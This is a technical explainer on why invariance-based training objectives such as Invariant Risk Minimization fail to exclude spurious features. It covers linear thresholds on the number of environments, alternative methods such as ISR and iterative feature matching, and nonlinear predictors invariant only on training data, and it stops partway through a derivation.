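# Why invariance-based training objectives fail in nonlinear and overparameterized models

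## What an invariance objective asks of a predictor

Invariance-based training objectives are meant to produce models that work on data unlike their training data. They use examples from several sources or conditions and penalize a model when the best way to use its features changes from one condition to the next. The aim is a model that relies only on features with a stable relation to the right answer. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed the best-known of these objectives, IRM. Later theorems and counterexamples showed that a model can avoid such a penalty and still rely on features that fail elsewhere, especially when the model is nonlinear or has enough parameters to fit every training example.

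### The cow on the beach

Arjovsky and colleagues motivated IRM with a thought experiment about training an image classifier to tell cows from camels. Most of the cow photographs show green pasture and most of the camel photographs show desert, so the classifier can reach a low training error by labeling green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels. It then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach.

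*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports that a commercial image recognizer's top label for a cow in a pasture was "cow", with confidence 0.99, but that its top five labels for a cow on a beach included "water" and "seashore" and not "cow". The main experiment used images from wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. A classifier trained on images from ten camera locations got 19.06% of new images from those locations wrong, and 41.04% of images from nine other locations, although the region and the kinds of animal were the same. Cropping each image to the animal lowered the two error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%. The error rate was still more than twice as high at the new locations, so the scenery around the animal probably does not explain the whole gap.

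Ordinary training gives a model no reason to avoid such shortcuts. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) pools all the training data and minimizes the average loss, so any feature that predicts the label on average is worth using. A few counterexamples in the training set may not help. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) argues that a model can learn the green-and-beige rule for most images and memorize the few cows on beaches. It then has zero training error but still misclassifies every new cow on a beach.

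Pooling also discards useful information. Suppose that 80% of the cow photographs from one country show pasture, and 90% of those from another. The link between cows and grass is strong in both countries, but its variation suggests that it may not hold in a third. IRM therefore separates the data into *environments*, which are data distributions that share the same prediction task, such as photographs from one country or scans from one hospital. An *invariant* feature has the same relation to the label in every environment, while a *spurious* feature has a relation that changes. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) calls spurious features "environmental features". The number of dimensions of the spurious features, $d_s$, is important later in this report.

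The goal is a predictor $f$ with low *robust error*, meaning the worst error over all the environments that the problem allows, including those nobody has sampled. If $R^e(f)$ stands for the expected loss of $f$ in environment $e$, and $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ for the set of all these environments, the robust error is

$$\max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^e(f).$$

A small regression problem from Arjovsky and colleagues makes the difference concrete. The task is to predict $Y$ from two inputs:

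$$X_1 \sim N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y = X_1 + N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 = Y + N(0,1).$$

Here $X_1$ is a cause of $Y$, $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$, and the environments differ in $\sigma^2$. Least squares on both inputs gives $X_1$ the coefficient $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ and $X_2$ the coefficient $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$. With two training environments of equal size, at $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$, ERM gives them weights of about 0.06 and 0.94. Because ERM relies almost entirely on $X_2$, an environment that sets $X_2$ to an arbitrarily large value makes its predictions badly wrong. Regression on $X_1$ alone gives the coefficient 1 for every $\sigma^2$. This predictor has a higher training error, but it is the only one whose robust error stays finite.

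### The constraint and the penalty

IRM splits a predictor into two parts. A *representation* $\Phi$ maps the input to features, and a *classifier* $w$ maps the features to a prediction (the name applies even when the task is regression). The objective is ERM with a constraint:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{such that} \quad R^e(w \circ \Phi) \le R^e(v \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every classifier } v \text{ and every training environment } e.$$

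The same $w$ must be the best possible classifier on top of $\Phi$ in each training environment separately. A predictor that meets this condition is *feasible*, whether or not it stays invariant in new environments.

For the squared loss and the logistic loss the constraint has an equivalent form that is easier to reason with. Under squared loss, the best prediction from a feature value $h$ is the average label among inputs with that value. Under logistic loss with two classes it is the log-odds, which the same average determines. So a single $w$ is optimal everywhere exactly when

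$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = h] = \mathbb{E}[Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'}) = h]$$

for every pair of environments and every $h$ that both can produce. If $\Phi$ reports only the background color, the share of cows among green pictures has to be the same in both countries, and when it differs the constraint rules this $\Phi$ out.

The last condition on $h$ limits the equation to values where the *supports* overlap, a support being the set of values that a distribution can produce. If a representation also encodes which country a picture comes from, the two countries share no feature values, so the representation satisfies the constraint trivially. A representation that maps every input to the same value also satisfies the constraint if the average label is the same in every country, but it predicts badly, so the loss term penalizes it.

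Solving the constrained problem directly is hard, because every candidate $\Phi$ calls for a separate search for the best classifier in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues first considered penalizing the distance between $w$ and each environment's best classifier. In the regression example this distance misbehaves exactly where it matters. As $\Phi$ shrinks $X_2$ towards zero, the best classifier compensates with an ever larger coefficient, and the penalty drops to zero only at the single point where $X_2$ vanishes. They settled on a gradient instead. And since scaling $\Phi$ up and $w$ down by the same factor changes no prediction, they fixed $w$ at the number 1 and let $\Phi$ be the whole predictor. The result is the practical version, IRMv1:

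$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2.$$

The penalty depends on how the loss changes when the model's output is multiplied by a dummy scale $w$ near 1. If moving $w$ slightly away from 1 would lower the loss in some environment, the gradient with respect to $w$ is nonzero there, which adds to the penalty.

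The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes a nonzero gradient. At $\lambda = 0$ the objective is plain ERM. As $\lambda$ goes to infinity, only predictors with zero gradient in every training environment remain, and the loss term chooses among them. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) compare the two limits in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* and stress that the second is not IRM itself, because it requires only that no rescaling of the output lowers the loss. They knew of no principled way to choose $\lambda$.

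In the regression example the penalty does its job. For $\Phi = aX_1 + bX_2$ the gradient is, up to a constant factor,

$$\sigma^2\,(a^2 + 2ab + 2b^2 - a - 2b) + b^2.$$

This expression must equal zero at both $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the bracketed term is zero, so $b^2 = 0$ and therefore $a^2 = a$. The linear rules that satisfy both equations are $a = 0$, which always predicts zero, and $a = 1$, which is the invariant rule. Minimizing the loss term gives the second.

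Arjovsky and colleagues also tested IRMv1 on a neural network, using a task called Colored MNIST. The model classifies handwritten digits as below 5 or not, but a quarter of the labels were flipped at random, so a model that uses only shape can be at most 75% accurate. They colored each digit red or green so that color matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment. ERM had an accuracy of 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test environment, while IRMv1 had 70.8% and 66.9%.

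The striking result of the 2019 experiments was partly due to how the settings were chosen. Kamath and colleagues point out that IRMv1's settings were chosen using the test environment, while ERM's were chosen arbitrarily. When they used random settings for both methods and squared loss, IRMv1 still had the lower test loss. But choosing among those IRMv1 models by their training objective would have produced one that did notably worse on the test than always predicting zero. Lopez-Paz now describes the evidence that IRM improves on ERM as limited.

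Other objectives equalize different quantities across environments. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger et al., 2020) penalizes the variance of the environments' losses, and other methods match the gradients of those losses. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their negative theorems to several of these alternatives, so several of the failures below are not specific to IRM.

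### What has to go right

Lopez-Paz calls the practical problem "doubly underspecified" because training supplies only some of the environments and only finitely many examples from each. A few other things can go wrong, and it helps to distinguish them because fixing one may not fix the others.

The constraint first has to exclude the spurious features. If 80% of cows stand on grass in both training countries, the background passes as invariant because its association with cows doesn't vary. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies IRM to text classification, makes this dependence explicit and builds training environments in which the strength of the spurious cues differs. Some variation may still not be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that, in a linear model, IRM still relies on spurious features when there are $d_s$ or fewer environments.

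The penalty must also accurately represent the invariance constraint. IRMv1's penalty tests only rescaling of the classifier, and Kamath and colleagues found predictors that have zero penalty but are not invariant.

Finite samples also cause difficulty, because equality between environments is a property of distributions, and every correlation in a finite sample is slightly off. Kamath and colleagues note that applying the exact constraint to such data will very likely leave no invariant predictor. A finite $\lambda$ allows for this noise, but it also allows small real violations. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports that, on Colored MNIST, both ERM and IRM improved as the environments became more diverse, with IRM gaining more on the worst-off group. The results suggest that invariance methods are least reliable when diversity and sample size are both small.

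Even when every feasible predictor is truly invariant, the loss can pick the wrong one, as Kamath and colleagues showed with an example. Two inputs $X_1$ and $X_2$ take the values −1, 0 and 1, and the label is −1 or 1. In every environment the expected label is $0.3X_1$ given $X_1$ alone and $0.3X_2$ given $X_2$ alone, so either input supports an invariant predictor, but no invariant predictor uses both. The environments differ in a parameter $\theta$, between −1/6 and 1/3, which controls how often $X_2$ is zero and therefore uninformative. The predictor based on $X_1$ has a loss of 0.47 everywhere, while the one based on $X_2$ has a loss of $0.47 + 0.09\,\theta$. If $\theta$ is negative in all the training environments, IRM prefers the predictor based on $X_2$, whose loss rises towards 0.5, the loss of always predicting zero, as $\theta$ grows. $X_2$ is not spurious, since its relation to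 the label is stable, but its usefulness varies across environments.

Finally, the result has to hold outside the training data. The constraint compares the training environments only at feature values that occur in them, so it doesn't restrict the predictor elsewhere. This matters little for a linear predictor, because its values at enough points determine it everywhere. A nonlinear predictor can follow the invariant rule on the training data and a different rule outside it.

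### The linear guarantee and the open nonlinear case

Arjovsky and colleagues did prove that invariance on the training environments can carry over to all environments, for linear models. In their theorem the label depends linearly on hidden variables $Z_1$, plus noise that is independent of $Z_1$ and averages zero. The model observes a $d$-dimensional input $X$, a linear mixture of $Z_1$ and other variables $Z_2$, and $Z_2$ may correlate with the noise in any way at all. Some linear map must be able to recover $Z_1$ from $X$. The representation $\Phi$ is a matrix of rank $r$. If more than

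$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

training environments lie in "linear general position", then $\Phi$ yields an invariant predictor on the training environments exactly when it yields one on all environments.

General position requires the environments to be diverse, and the proof uses this diversity to rule out incorrect predictors. Suppose a feasible predictor differs from the correct one. The optimality condition in each environment then gives a vector that $\Phi$ maps to zero. Because $\Phi$ has rank $r$, it maps only a $(d-r)$-dimensional subspace to zero, but under general position the vectors from the different environments span more than $d-r$ dimensions, so no such predictor exists. The requirement is mild once there are enough environments, since the covariance matrices that violate it form a set of measure zero.

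The hardest condition to meet is the number of environments. For an input with 100 dimensions, a representation of rank 50 needs more than 52 environments and one of rank 1 needs more than 199. Arjovsky and colleagues called the theorem pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments. The theorem also doesn't address whether training will reach the right $\Phi$. The IRMv1 objective is not convex even for linear models, and the solution depends on where the optimizer starts.

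"Invariant Risk Minimization" (2019) gives no guarantee for nonlinear models. The natural plan was to assume that each environment's gradient condition removes one degree of freedom from the possible representations, so that enough diverse environments would leave only the invariant predictor. Arjovsky et al. were "unable to phrase such a 'nonlinear general position' assumption" and prove that it almost always holds, as they had in the linear case. They also left for future work whether there are non-invariant predictors that neither the loss term nor the invariance penalty would rule out.

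## Too few environments for the number of spurious features

The guarantee that Arjovsky and colleagues proved for linear models doesn't cover the case of too few environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that, in a simple classification model, the environments have to outnumber the spurious dimensions. More data and better optimization don't lower this requirement, because the proof already assumes unlimited data from each environment and an optimizer that finds the best solution.

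### The Gaussian model

Each example has a label $y$ that equals 1 with a fixed probability $\eta$ and −1 otherwise. Two groups of hidden features depend on the label:

$$z_c \sim N(y\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_s \sim N(y\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I).$$

The $d_c$ invariant features $z_c$ have the same mean vector $\mu_c$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$ in every environment. For the $d_s$ spurious features $z_s$, the mean vector $\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$ depend on the environment $e$. In the cow photographs, $z_c$ might describe the shape of the animal and $z_s$ the scenery, and $\mu_e$ would measure how strongly pasture is associated with cows in country $e$. The model receives only an input $x$ that mixes the two groups. In the linear case, the mixing is multiplication by a fixed matrix, and both groups can be recovered from $x$.

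If a feature has mean $ym$ and variance $s^2$ given the label, the log-odds of the label are $2m/s^2$ times the feature's value, plus a constant that depends on $\eta$. The best coefficient therefore depends only on the ratio $m/s^2$. For the invariant features, the best coefficients are $2\mu_c/\sigma_c^2$ in every environment, and Rosenfeld and colleagues call the predictor that uses exactly these features the *optimal invariant predictor*. A single spurious feature usually has a different ratio in each environment, so the IRM constraint excludes it. However, some combination of spurious features may have the same ratio in every training environment, and the constraint would not exclude that combination.

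### The threshold

A linear representation has the form $\Phi = Az_c + Bz_s$, and it ignores the spurious features exactly when $B = 0$. Let $E$ be the number of training environments. The main linear theorem of Rosenfeld and colleagues has two parts:

- If $E > d_s$ and the environments are sufficiently diverse, every feasible linear representation with a nonzero classifier has $B = 0$.
- If $E \le d_s$ and the mean vectors $\mu_e$ are linearly independent, there is a feasible linear representation with $B \neq 0$. It has a lower training loss and a lower training error rate than the optimal invariant predictor.

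IRM minimizes the loss among feasible predictors, so in the case $E \le d_s$ its solution has to use spurious features.

The proof for few environments constructs the harmful representation directly. It looks for a direction $p$ of length 1 in the space of spurious features such that

$$p \cdot \mu_e = \sigma_e^2\,\tilde\mu \quad \text{for every training environment } e,$$

where $\tilde\mu$ is a constant. These are $E$ linear equations in $d_s$ unknowns, so they have a solution when $E \le d_s$ and the means are linearly independent. The feature $p \cdot z_s$ then has mean $y\sigma_e^2\tilde\mu$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$. Its ratio is $\tilde\mu$ in every environment, so the coefficient $2\tilde\mu$ is optimal in all of them, although the distribution of the feature itself may vary. A representation made of $z_c$ and $p \cdot z_s$ is therefore feasible. It also contains strictly more information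 about the label than $z_c$ alone, which is why its loss is lower.

For the other part, suppose that one classifier $w$ is optimal on top of $\Phi$ in every environment. Writing out the optimality condition and collecting the terms gives

$$\sigma_e^2\,u - 2B\mu_e = v,$$

where the vectors $u = BB^\top w$ and $v = 2A\mu_c - \sigma_c^2 AA^\top w$ are the same in every environment. If all the variances $\sigma_e^2$ are equal, subtracting one environment's equation from another's shows that $B$ maps the difference between their means to zero. With $d_s + 1$ means in general position (for two spurious dimensions, three means that aren't on one line) these differences span the whole spurious space, so $B = 0$.

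If the variances differ, $u$ can also be nonzero when $\sigma_e^2$ is a linear function of $\mu_e$ plus a constant. Rosenfeld and colleagues exclude this case with a condition on the variances that they describe as lax. But with exactly $d_s + 1$ means in general position, such a function always exists, because it has $d_s + 1$ free coefficients. For example, suppose there is one invariant feature with mean and variance 1, and one spurious feature with mean 3 and variance 1 in one environment and mean 5 and variance 2 in another. The sum $z_c + z_s$ has mean 4 and variance 2 in the first environment, and mean 6 and variance 3 in the second. The ratio of mean to variance is 2 in both, so the sum is feasible even though there are two environments and only one spurious dimension. It is more than 99% accurate in both, compared with 84% for the invariant feature alone. When the variances differ,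 the safe number of environments is therefore $d_s + 2$, which still grows linearly with the number of spurious dimensions.

Rosenfeld and colleagues checked the threshold in a simulation with three invariant and six spurious dimensions. A classifier could reach 71.9% accuracy using the invariant features, and 99.8% using the spurious ones as long as their relation to the label held. The researchers reversed that relation at test time. With up to six environments, IRM generally performed about as badly as ERM on the reversed data, and with more than six it performed much like the optimal invariant predictor. In a few runs with exactly six environments, it found the invariant solution. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that with six environments the harmful solution is a single point, which an optimizer can miss, whereas with fewer the harmful solutions form a subspace. Training was also unstable,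 and often collapsed to the ERM solution unless they tuned $\lambda$ and the learning rate carefully.

### An example with two environments

The smallest interesting case has one invariant feature and two spurious ones. Let all variances be 1, let the two labels be equally common, and let the invariant mean be 1. The spurious mean is $(2, 1)$ in one training environment and $(1, 2)$ in the other.

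Each spurious feature on its own is more informative in one environment than in the other, so neither is feasible. Their sum is different. With $p = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$,

$$p \cdot (2,1) = p \cdot (1,2) = \frac{3}{\sqrt 2} \approx 2.12.$$

The variances are equal, so $p \cdot z_s$ satisfies the condition with $\tilde\mu \approx 2.12$. The best classifier weights $z_c$ by 2 and $p \cdot z_s$ by about 4.24 in both environments.

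The invariant feature alone gives an accuracy of $F(1)$, or about 84%, where $F$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Adding $p \cdot z_s$ raises the accuracy to $F(\sqrt{1 + 4.5})$, or about 99%. Suppose that in a new environment the spurious mean is $(-2, -1)$. Up to a factor of 2, the predictor's score on an example with $y = 1$ is $z_c + 2.12\,(p \cdot z_s)$, which has mean $1 - 4.5 = -3.5$ and standard deviation 2.35. The accuracy falls to $F(-1.49)$, or about 7%.

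| Features used | Accuracy in both training environments | Accuracy when the spurious mean is $(-2,-1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $z_c$ only | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| $z_c$ and $p \cdot z_s$ | 99.0% | 6.8% |
| $p \cdot z_s$ only | 98.3% | 1.7% |

ERM and IRM give the same predictor here. In the pooled data, the spurious direction at right angles to $p$ has the same distribution for both labels, so the best linear predictor uses only $z_c$ and $p \cdot z_s$. That predictor already satisfies the IRM constraint, so adding it changes nothing. Penalizing the variance of the losses, as risk extrapolation does, wouldn't help either, because the two losses are equal.

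A third environment with spurious mean $(1, -1)$ rules out this predictor. In that environment, $p \cdot (1,-1) = 0$, so $p \cdot z_s$ carries no information about the label and its best coefficient is 0 instead of 4.24. No other nonzero $p$ works either, because matching the original two environments forces $p$ to be a multiple of $(1,1)$, and matching the third as well leaves only $p = 0$. The argument for equal variances also excludes representations that mix $z_c$ with the spurious features, since the differences between the three means span the plane.

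The third environment can rule out the 99% predictor only if its mean lies off the line through $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$. A mean of $(3,0)$ is on that line, so its product with $p$ is again 2.12 and the predictor would still be feasible.

### Predictors that use only spurious features

If $\tilde\mu$ is tiny, the feasible predictor with $B \neq 0$ could be almost the same as the invariant one, and then the theorem would matter little in practice. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore proved a further result. When $E \le d_s$ and the means are linearly independent, there is a feasible predictor that uses *no* invariant features and still has a lower error rate than the optimal invariant predictor in every environment where

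$$\sigma_e\,\tilde\mu > \frac{\|\mu_c\|}{\sigma_c} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2\,\sigma_e\,\tilde\mu\,\frac{\|\mu_c\|}{\sigma_c} \ge \left|\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\right|.$$

The left-hand condition compares how well $p \cdot z_s$ separates the two labels with how well the invariant features do. The other condition fails only if the labels are very unbalanced or the separation is very weak. In the example with two environments, the separation is 2.12 for $p \cdot z_s$ and 1 for the invariant features, and the labels are balanced, so the result applies. The predictor based on $p \cdot z_s$ alone is 98.3% accurate in training and 1.7% accurate after the reversal.

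The condition is easiest to meet with few environments, since each additional one restricts $p$. With only the $(2,1)$ environment, $p$ could point straight along the mean, which gives $\tilde\mu = \sqrt 5 \approx 2.24$. Adding the environment with mean $(1,2)$ lowers $\tilde\mu$ to 2.12, and adding the one with mean $(1,-1)$ leaves no solution. In simulations at several dimensions and variances, Rosenfeld and colleagues found that the condition held until the number of environments was on the order of $d_s - d_c$. If the spurious dimensions greatly outnumber the invariant ones, as they expect for complex data such as images, this covers nearly the whole range below the threshold.

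### Comparison with the 2019 bound

The earlier theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues concerns regression and requires more than $d - r + d/r$ environments, where $d$ is the dimension of the input and $r$ is the rank of the representation. The two results are easiest to compare when the input has no redundant dimensions, so that $d = d_c + d_s$, and the representation recovers exactly the invariant features, so that $r = d_c$. The 2019 requirement is then more than

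$$d_s + 1 + \frac{d_s}{d_c}$$

environments. With 10 invariant and 90 spurious dimensions, that means more than 100 environments, while the threshold of Rosenfeld and colleagues is 90. The gap is much larger if the input is an image with thousands of pixels that depend on only 100 hidden features, because the 2019 bound grows with the number of pixels and the later one doesn't.

Arjovsky and colleagues found it encouraging that their bound falls as the rank rises, because a representation of higher rank discards less information. But the rank can't be chosen freely, since another of their theorems implies that a linear predictor has a feasible representation of rank $r$ only if the gradients of the environments' losses, taken at that predictor, span at most $d - r$ dimensions. Rosenfeld and colleagues object that nothing connects the rank to the IRM objective, so the bound doesn't guarantee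 anything about the solution that IRM returns. The bound also doesn't show that IRM fails with fewer environments, but Rosenfeld and colleagues' own theorem does.

Arjovsky and colleagues also believed that two environments were enough in some experiments because, in those problems, the average label given $\Phi$ can't match in both environments unless $\Phi$ extracts the invariant features. This is plausible for Colored MNIST, where the only spurious feature is color, and its reliability differs between environments. When there are several spurious features, the average label given a combination such as $p \cdot z_s$ can match across environments even if it doesn't match given any one of them alone.

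### Methods that need fewer environments

The threshold applies to IRM and several related objectives, but not to every possible method. In the Gaussian model, the invariant features have the same distribution given the label in every environment. IRM doesn't use this fact, because its constraint compares only the average label given the features. Methods that do use it can often work with fewer environments, if the spurious features also vary in a suitable way.

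Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, proposed a method whose required number of environments grows with the logarithm of $d_s$. It divides the training environments into small separate groups and uses a new group in each round. Each round finds the largest projection of the current features whose second moments, given the label, match across the environments in that group. The next round starts from the projected features, and the rounds stop when the number of remaining dimensions equals the number of invariant features. The method then trains an ordinary classifier on the remaining features.

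The saving depends on an extra assumption about the spurious covariances. In the original model, the spurious covariance is $\sigma_e^2 I$, the same variance in every direction. Chen and colleagues replaced it with

$$\Sigma_e = \overline{\Sigma}_e + G_e G_e^\top,$$

where $\overline{\Sigma}_e$ can be any covariance matrix of bounded size and the entries of $G_e$ are independent standard normal random numbers, drawn separately for each environment. Because of this randomness, a combination of spurious features that happens to match in one group is unlikely to match in the next. Each round then removes a constant fraction of the remaining spurious dimensions, and about $\log d_s$ rounds suffice with high probability. The number of environments per round is constant only up to further logarithmic factors. The method also needs to know the number of invariant features, and the proof assumes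 linear mixing and unlimited data.

The random covariances don't rescue IRM. Chen and colleagues proved that if $E \le d_s$ and the means are linearly independent, there is still a nonzero vector $u$ with

$$u^\top \Sigma_e u = u^\top \mu_e \quad \text{in every training environment.}$$

The mean of the feature $u \cdot z_s$ then equals its variance (for $y = 1$) in every environment, so its ratio is always 1 and the feature is feasible. The proof uses the fact that, for each environment, the vectors that satisfy the equation form an ellipsoid through the origin. If $d_s$ of these surfaces intersect transversally in a $d_s$-dimensional space, they meet in an even number of points, so they must also meet at a nonzero vector. In the example with two environments, the ellipsoids are circles that cross at the origin and at $(1.5, 1.5)$, a multiple of $p$.

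ERM also remains unreliable. Chen and colleagues showed that a linear classifier will be wrong at least half the time after the spurious means change sign if its accuracy in every training environment is at least

$$F\!\left(\frac{2\|\mu_c\|}{\min(\sigma_c, \sigma_s)}\right),$$

where $\sigma_s^2$ is a lower bound on the spurious variance in any direction. The invariant features can contribute only so much to the accuracy, so a classifier above this level must depend more on the spurious features than on the invariant ones. The same reasoning covers the example with two environments, where the level is 97.7% and the predictor reaches 99%.

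In a Gaussian simulation with 3 invariant and 32 spurious dimensions, iterative feature matching had the highest test accuracy at each number of environments tested, from 3 to 15. The evidence from images is less direct because it comes from a simpler method, which trains a network while matching its features across environments. Chen and colleagues tested this method on handwritten digits with an added row of noise pixels, where the noise depended on the digit and varied differently in each of 12 environments. They expected the full method to fail on this data because its matching stage doesn't look for features that predict the label. In a three-layer network, the simpler method reached 77.9% accuracy when it matched features at every layer and 65.2% when it matched only the last, compared with 56.1% for IRM and 56.0% for ERM. Chen and colleagues selected every method's settings by test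 accuracy, so these figures probably overstate what a user without test data would get.

Chen and colleagues also noted that, under their assumption, two environments are enough for a much simpler algorithm. Within one class, it subtracts one environment's covariance matrix from the other's. The invariant features contribute equally to both matrices and cancel, so the difference shows which directions are spurious. They called this algorithm "extremely brittle" because it relies so heavily on the data model.

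Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, developed the same idea for the original Gaussian model, under the name ISR-Cov. If two environments have spurious variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$, and $M$ is the part of the mixing matrix that multiplies $z_s$, the difference between the class covariances is

$$(\sigma_1^2 - \sigma_2^2)\,MM^\top.$$

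Directions in which this matrix is zero carry only invariant features, and ERM on those directions gives the optimal invariant predictor. Instead of requiring many environments, ISR-Cov assumes that at least two have different spurious variances. The means can be arbitrary. When the spurious variances are equal across all environments, as in the example above, the matrix is zero and provides no information to ISR-Cov.

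Their other method, ISR-Mean, uses the average input of one class in each environment. Only the spurious part of this average varies across environments, so any direction of variation is spurious. ISR-Mean needs no condition on the variances and avoids IRM's difficult optimization, but it still requires $d_s + 1$ environments. With only the means $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$, it would detect variation only along $(1,-1)$, so it couldn't distinguish $p \cdot z_s$ from the invariant feature.

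Extra classes can reduce the number of environments needed. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) showed that with $k$ classes about $d_s/k + 1$ environments suffice, because each environment supplies $k$ class means instead of one. This assumes that the class means aren't redundant. In the original two-class model they are, since the mean for $y = -1$ is the negative of the mean for $y = 1$. Without this symmetry, two classes would need about $d_s/2 + 1$ environments. The paper's regression version again needs $d_s + 1$.

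All these methods require the distribution of the invariant features given the label to stay the same across environments. The regression example of Arjovsky and colleagues violates this condition. There, $X_1$ causes $Y$, and the variance of $X_1$ given $Y$ is $\sigma^2/2$, where $\sigma^2$ differs between environments. A method that matches distributions would reject $X_1$, while IRM correctly keeps it.

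In simulations with five invariant and five spurious dimensions, Wang and colleagues confirmed the predicted numbers of environments. ISR-Mean matched the optimal invariant predictor once there were more than five environments, and ISR-Cov matched it with two when the spurious variances differed. Real images aren't linear mixtures of Gaussian features, so they applied the methods to the features of a trained network and replaced only its last layer. One test used Waterbirds, where a model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds although most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. For a network trained with ERM, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 62.9% to 76.1% with ISR-Mean and to 82.5% with ISR-Cov. For a network trained to do well on its worst group, this accuracy was 90.8% originally, 90.4% with ISR-Mean and 91.0% with ISR-Cov.

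The Waterbirds gains are useful, but they don't test the theorems. The experiment used only two environments, which is too few for ISR-Mean's guarantee if the network's features have more than one spurious dimension. Wang and colleagues also defined the environments by background, so whoever prepared the data already knew which feature was spurious.

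## Nonlinear predictors that are invariant only on the training data

In a linear model, training on enough environments can rule out every spurious feature, because each environment constrains the predictor across the whole input space. A nonlinear predictor that ignores the spurious features in one region of the input space may still rely on them in another.

### Environments with no inputs in common

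Suppose two hospitals supply chest X-rays for training a pneumonia detector, and each hospital's scanner prints its own mark in the corner of every image. A shadow on the lung matches the diagnosis in 80% of the images at both hospitals. The patient's position is a spurious feature that matches the diagnosis in 95% of the images at hospital A and 85% at hospital B, because staff tend to scan the sickest patients lying down. Half the patients have pneumonia, and shadow and position are independent given the diagnosis.

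If the model's only inputs are the shadow and the position, the IRM constraint works as intended. It excludes position because the share of patients with pneumonia among those lying down differs between the hospitals. The shadow is the only feasible representation that carries any information about the diagnosis, and it gives an accuracy of 80%.

The marks change this completely. Take the identity representation, which passes on the whole image unchanged. No image from hospital A could have come from hospital B, so the constraint, which Arjovsky and colleagues impose only where supports overlap, is empty. The classifier

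$$w(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid X^e = x], \quad \text{where } e \text{ is the hospital whose mark appears in } x,$$

is optimal at both hospitals. No other function of the image has a lower average loss, so it is also the ERM solution, and IRM reduces to ERM. The practical penalty doesn't help either. Under squared loss, the gradient in IRMv1 is $2\,\mathbb{E}[(w(X)-Y)\,w(X)]$, which is zero at each hospital because $w(X)$ is the average label given $X$.

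This classifier follows position whenever position and shadow disagree, so it is 95% accurate at hospital A and 85% at hospital B. At a third hospital, where position matches the diagnosis in only 10% of images, its accuracy falls to 10% if it treats the new mark like either of the old ones. A linear classifier couldn't use the marks this way, because a mark can only shift the classifier's score, not change the weight on position.

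Penalizing the variance of the losses can also fail, because a flexible predictor that can read the mark can equalize losses that would otherwise differ between the two hospitals. At hospital A, it can use some irrelevant pixels as a source of randomness to reverse the position feature in one ninth of the images. The altered feature then matches the diagnosis 85% of the time at both hospitals, so the two losses are equal, and both are lower than the loss from using the shadow.

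The example is hypothetical, but in a study cited in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020), models for detecting COVID-19 from chest X-rays relied on where the data came from. The paper also points out that overlap can fail without such marks. If one environment consists of photographs of birds and another of sketches, even the ideal representation may map them to very different feature values, and then IRM has no advantage over ERM.

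### A switch at the edge of the training data

Disjoint environments are an extreme case. In the Gaussian model of the previous section, every value of the spurious features has some probability in every environment, so the constraint is never vacuous. The nonlinear theorem of Rosenfeld and colleagues shows that this makes little difference in high dimensions, because a predictor can violate the constraint with almost no penalty wherever there is almost no training data.

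The theorem allows the input to be any function of the hidden features $z_c$ and $z_s$ from which both can be recovered. For simplicity, let every spurious variance be 1. Around each training mean $\mu_e$, and around $-\mu_e$ for the other label, place a ball of radius $\sqrt{\varepsilon d_s}$, where $\varepsilon$ is a number greater than 1. Let $\mathcal{B}$ be the region that the balls cover together. The representation is

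$$\Phi_\varepsilon(x) = \begin{cases} (z_c,\ 0) & \text{if } z_s \text{ is in } \mathcal{B}, \\ (z_c,\ z_s) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A single linear classifier applied to these features gives the invariant features their optimal coefficients and the spurious features the coefficients $\beta_{\text{ERM}}$ that minimize the pooled training loss. Inside the balls these spurious coefficients are multiplied by zero, so the predictor is exactly the optimal invariant predictor, while outside the balls it is the ERM predictor.

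Nearly all the training data lies inside. The squared distance between an example's spurious features and their mean is $d_s$ on average, and in high dimensions it rarely strays far from that average. The balls extend to a squared distance of $\varepsilon d_s$. The probability that a training example falls outside them is at most

$$p = \exp\!\left(-\frac{d_s \min(\varepsilon - 1,\ (\varepsilon-1)^2)}{8}\right).$$

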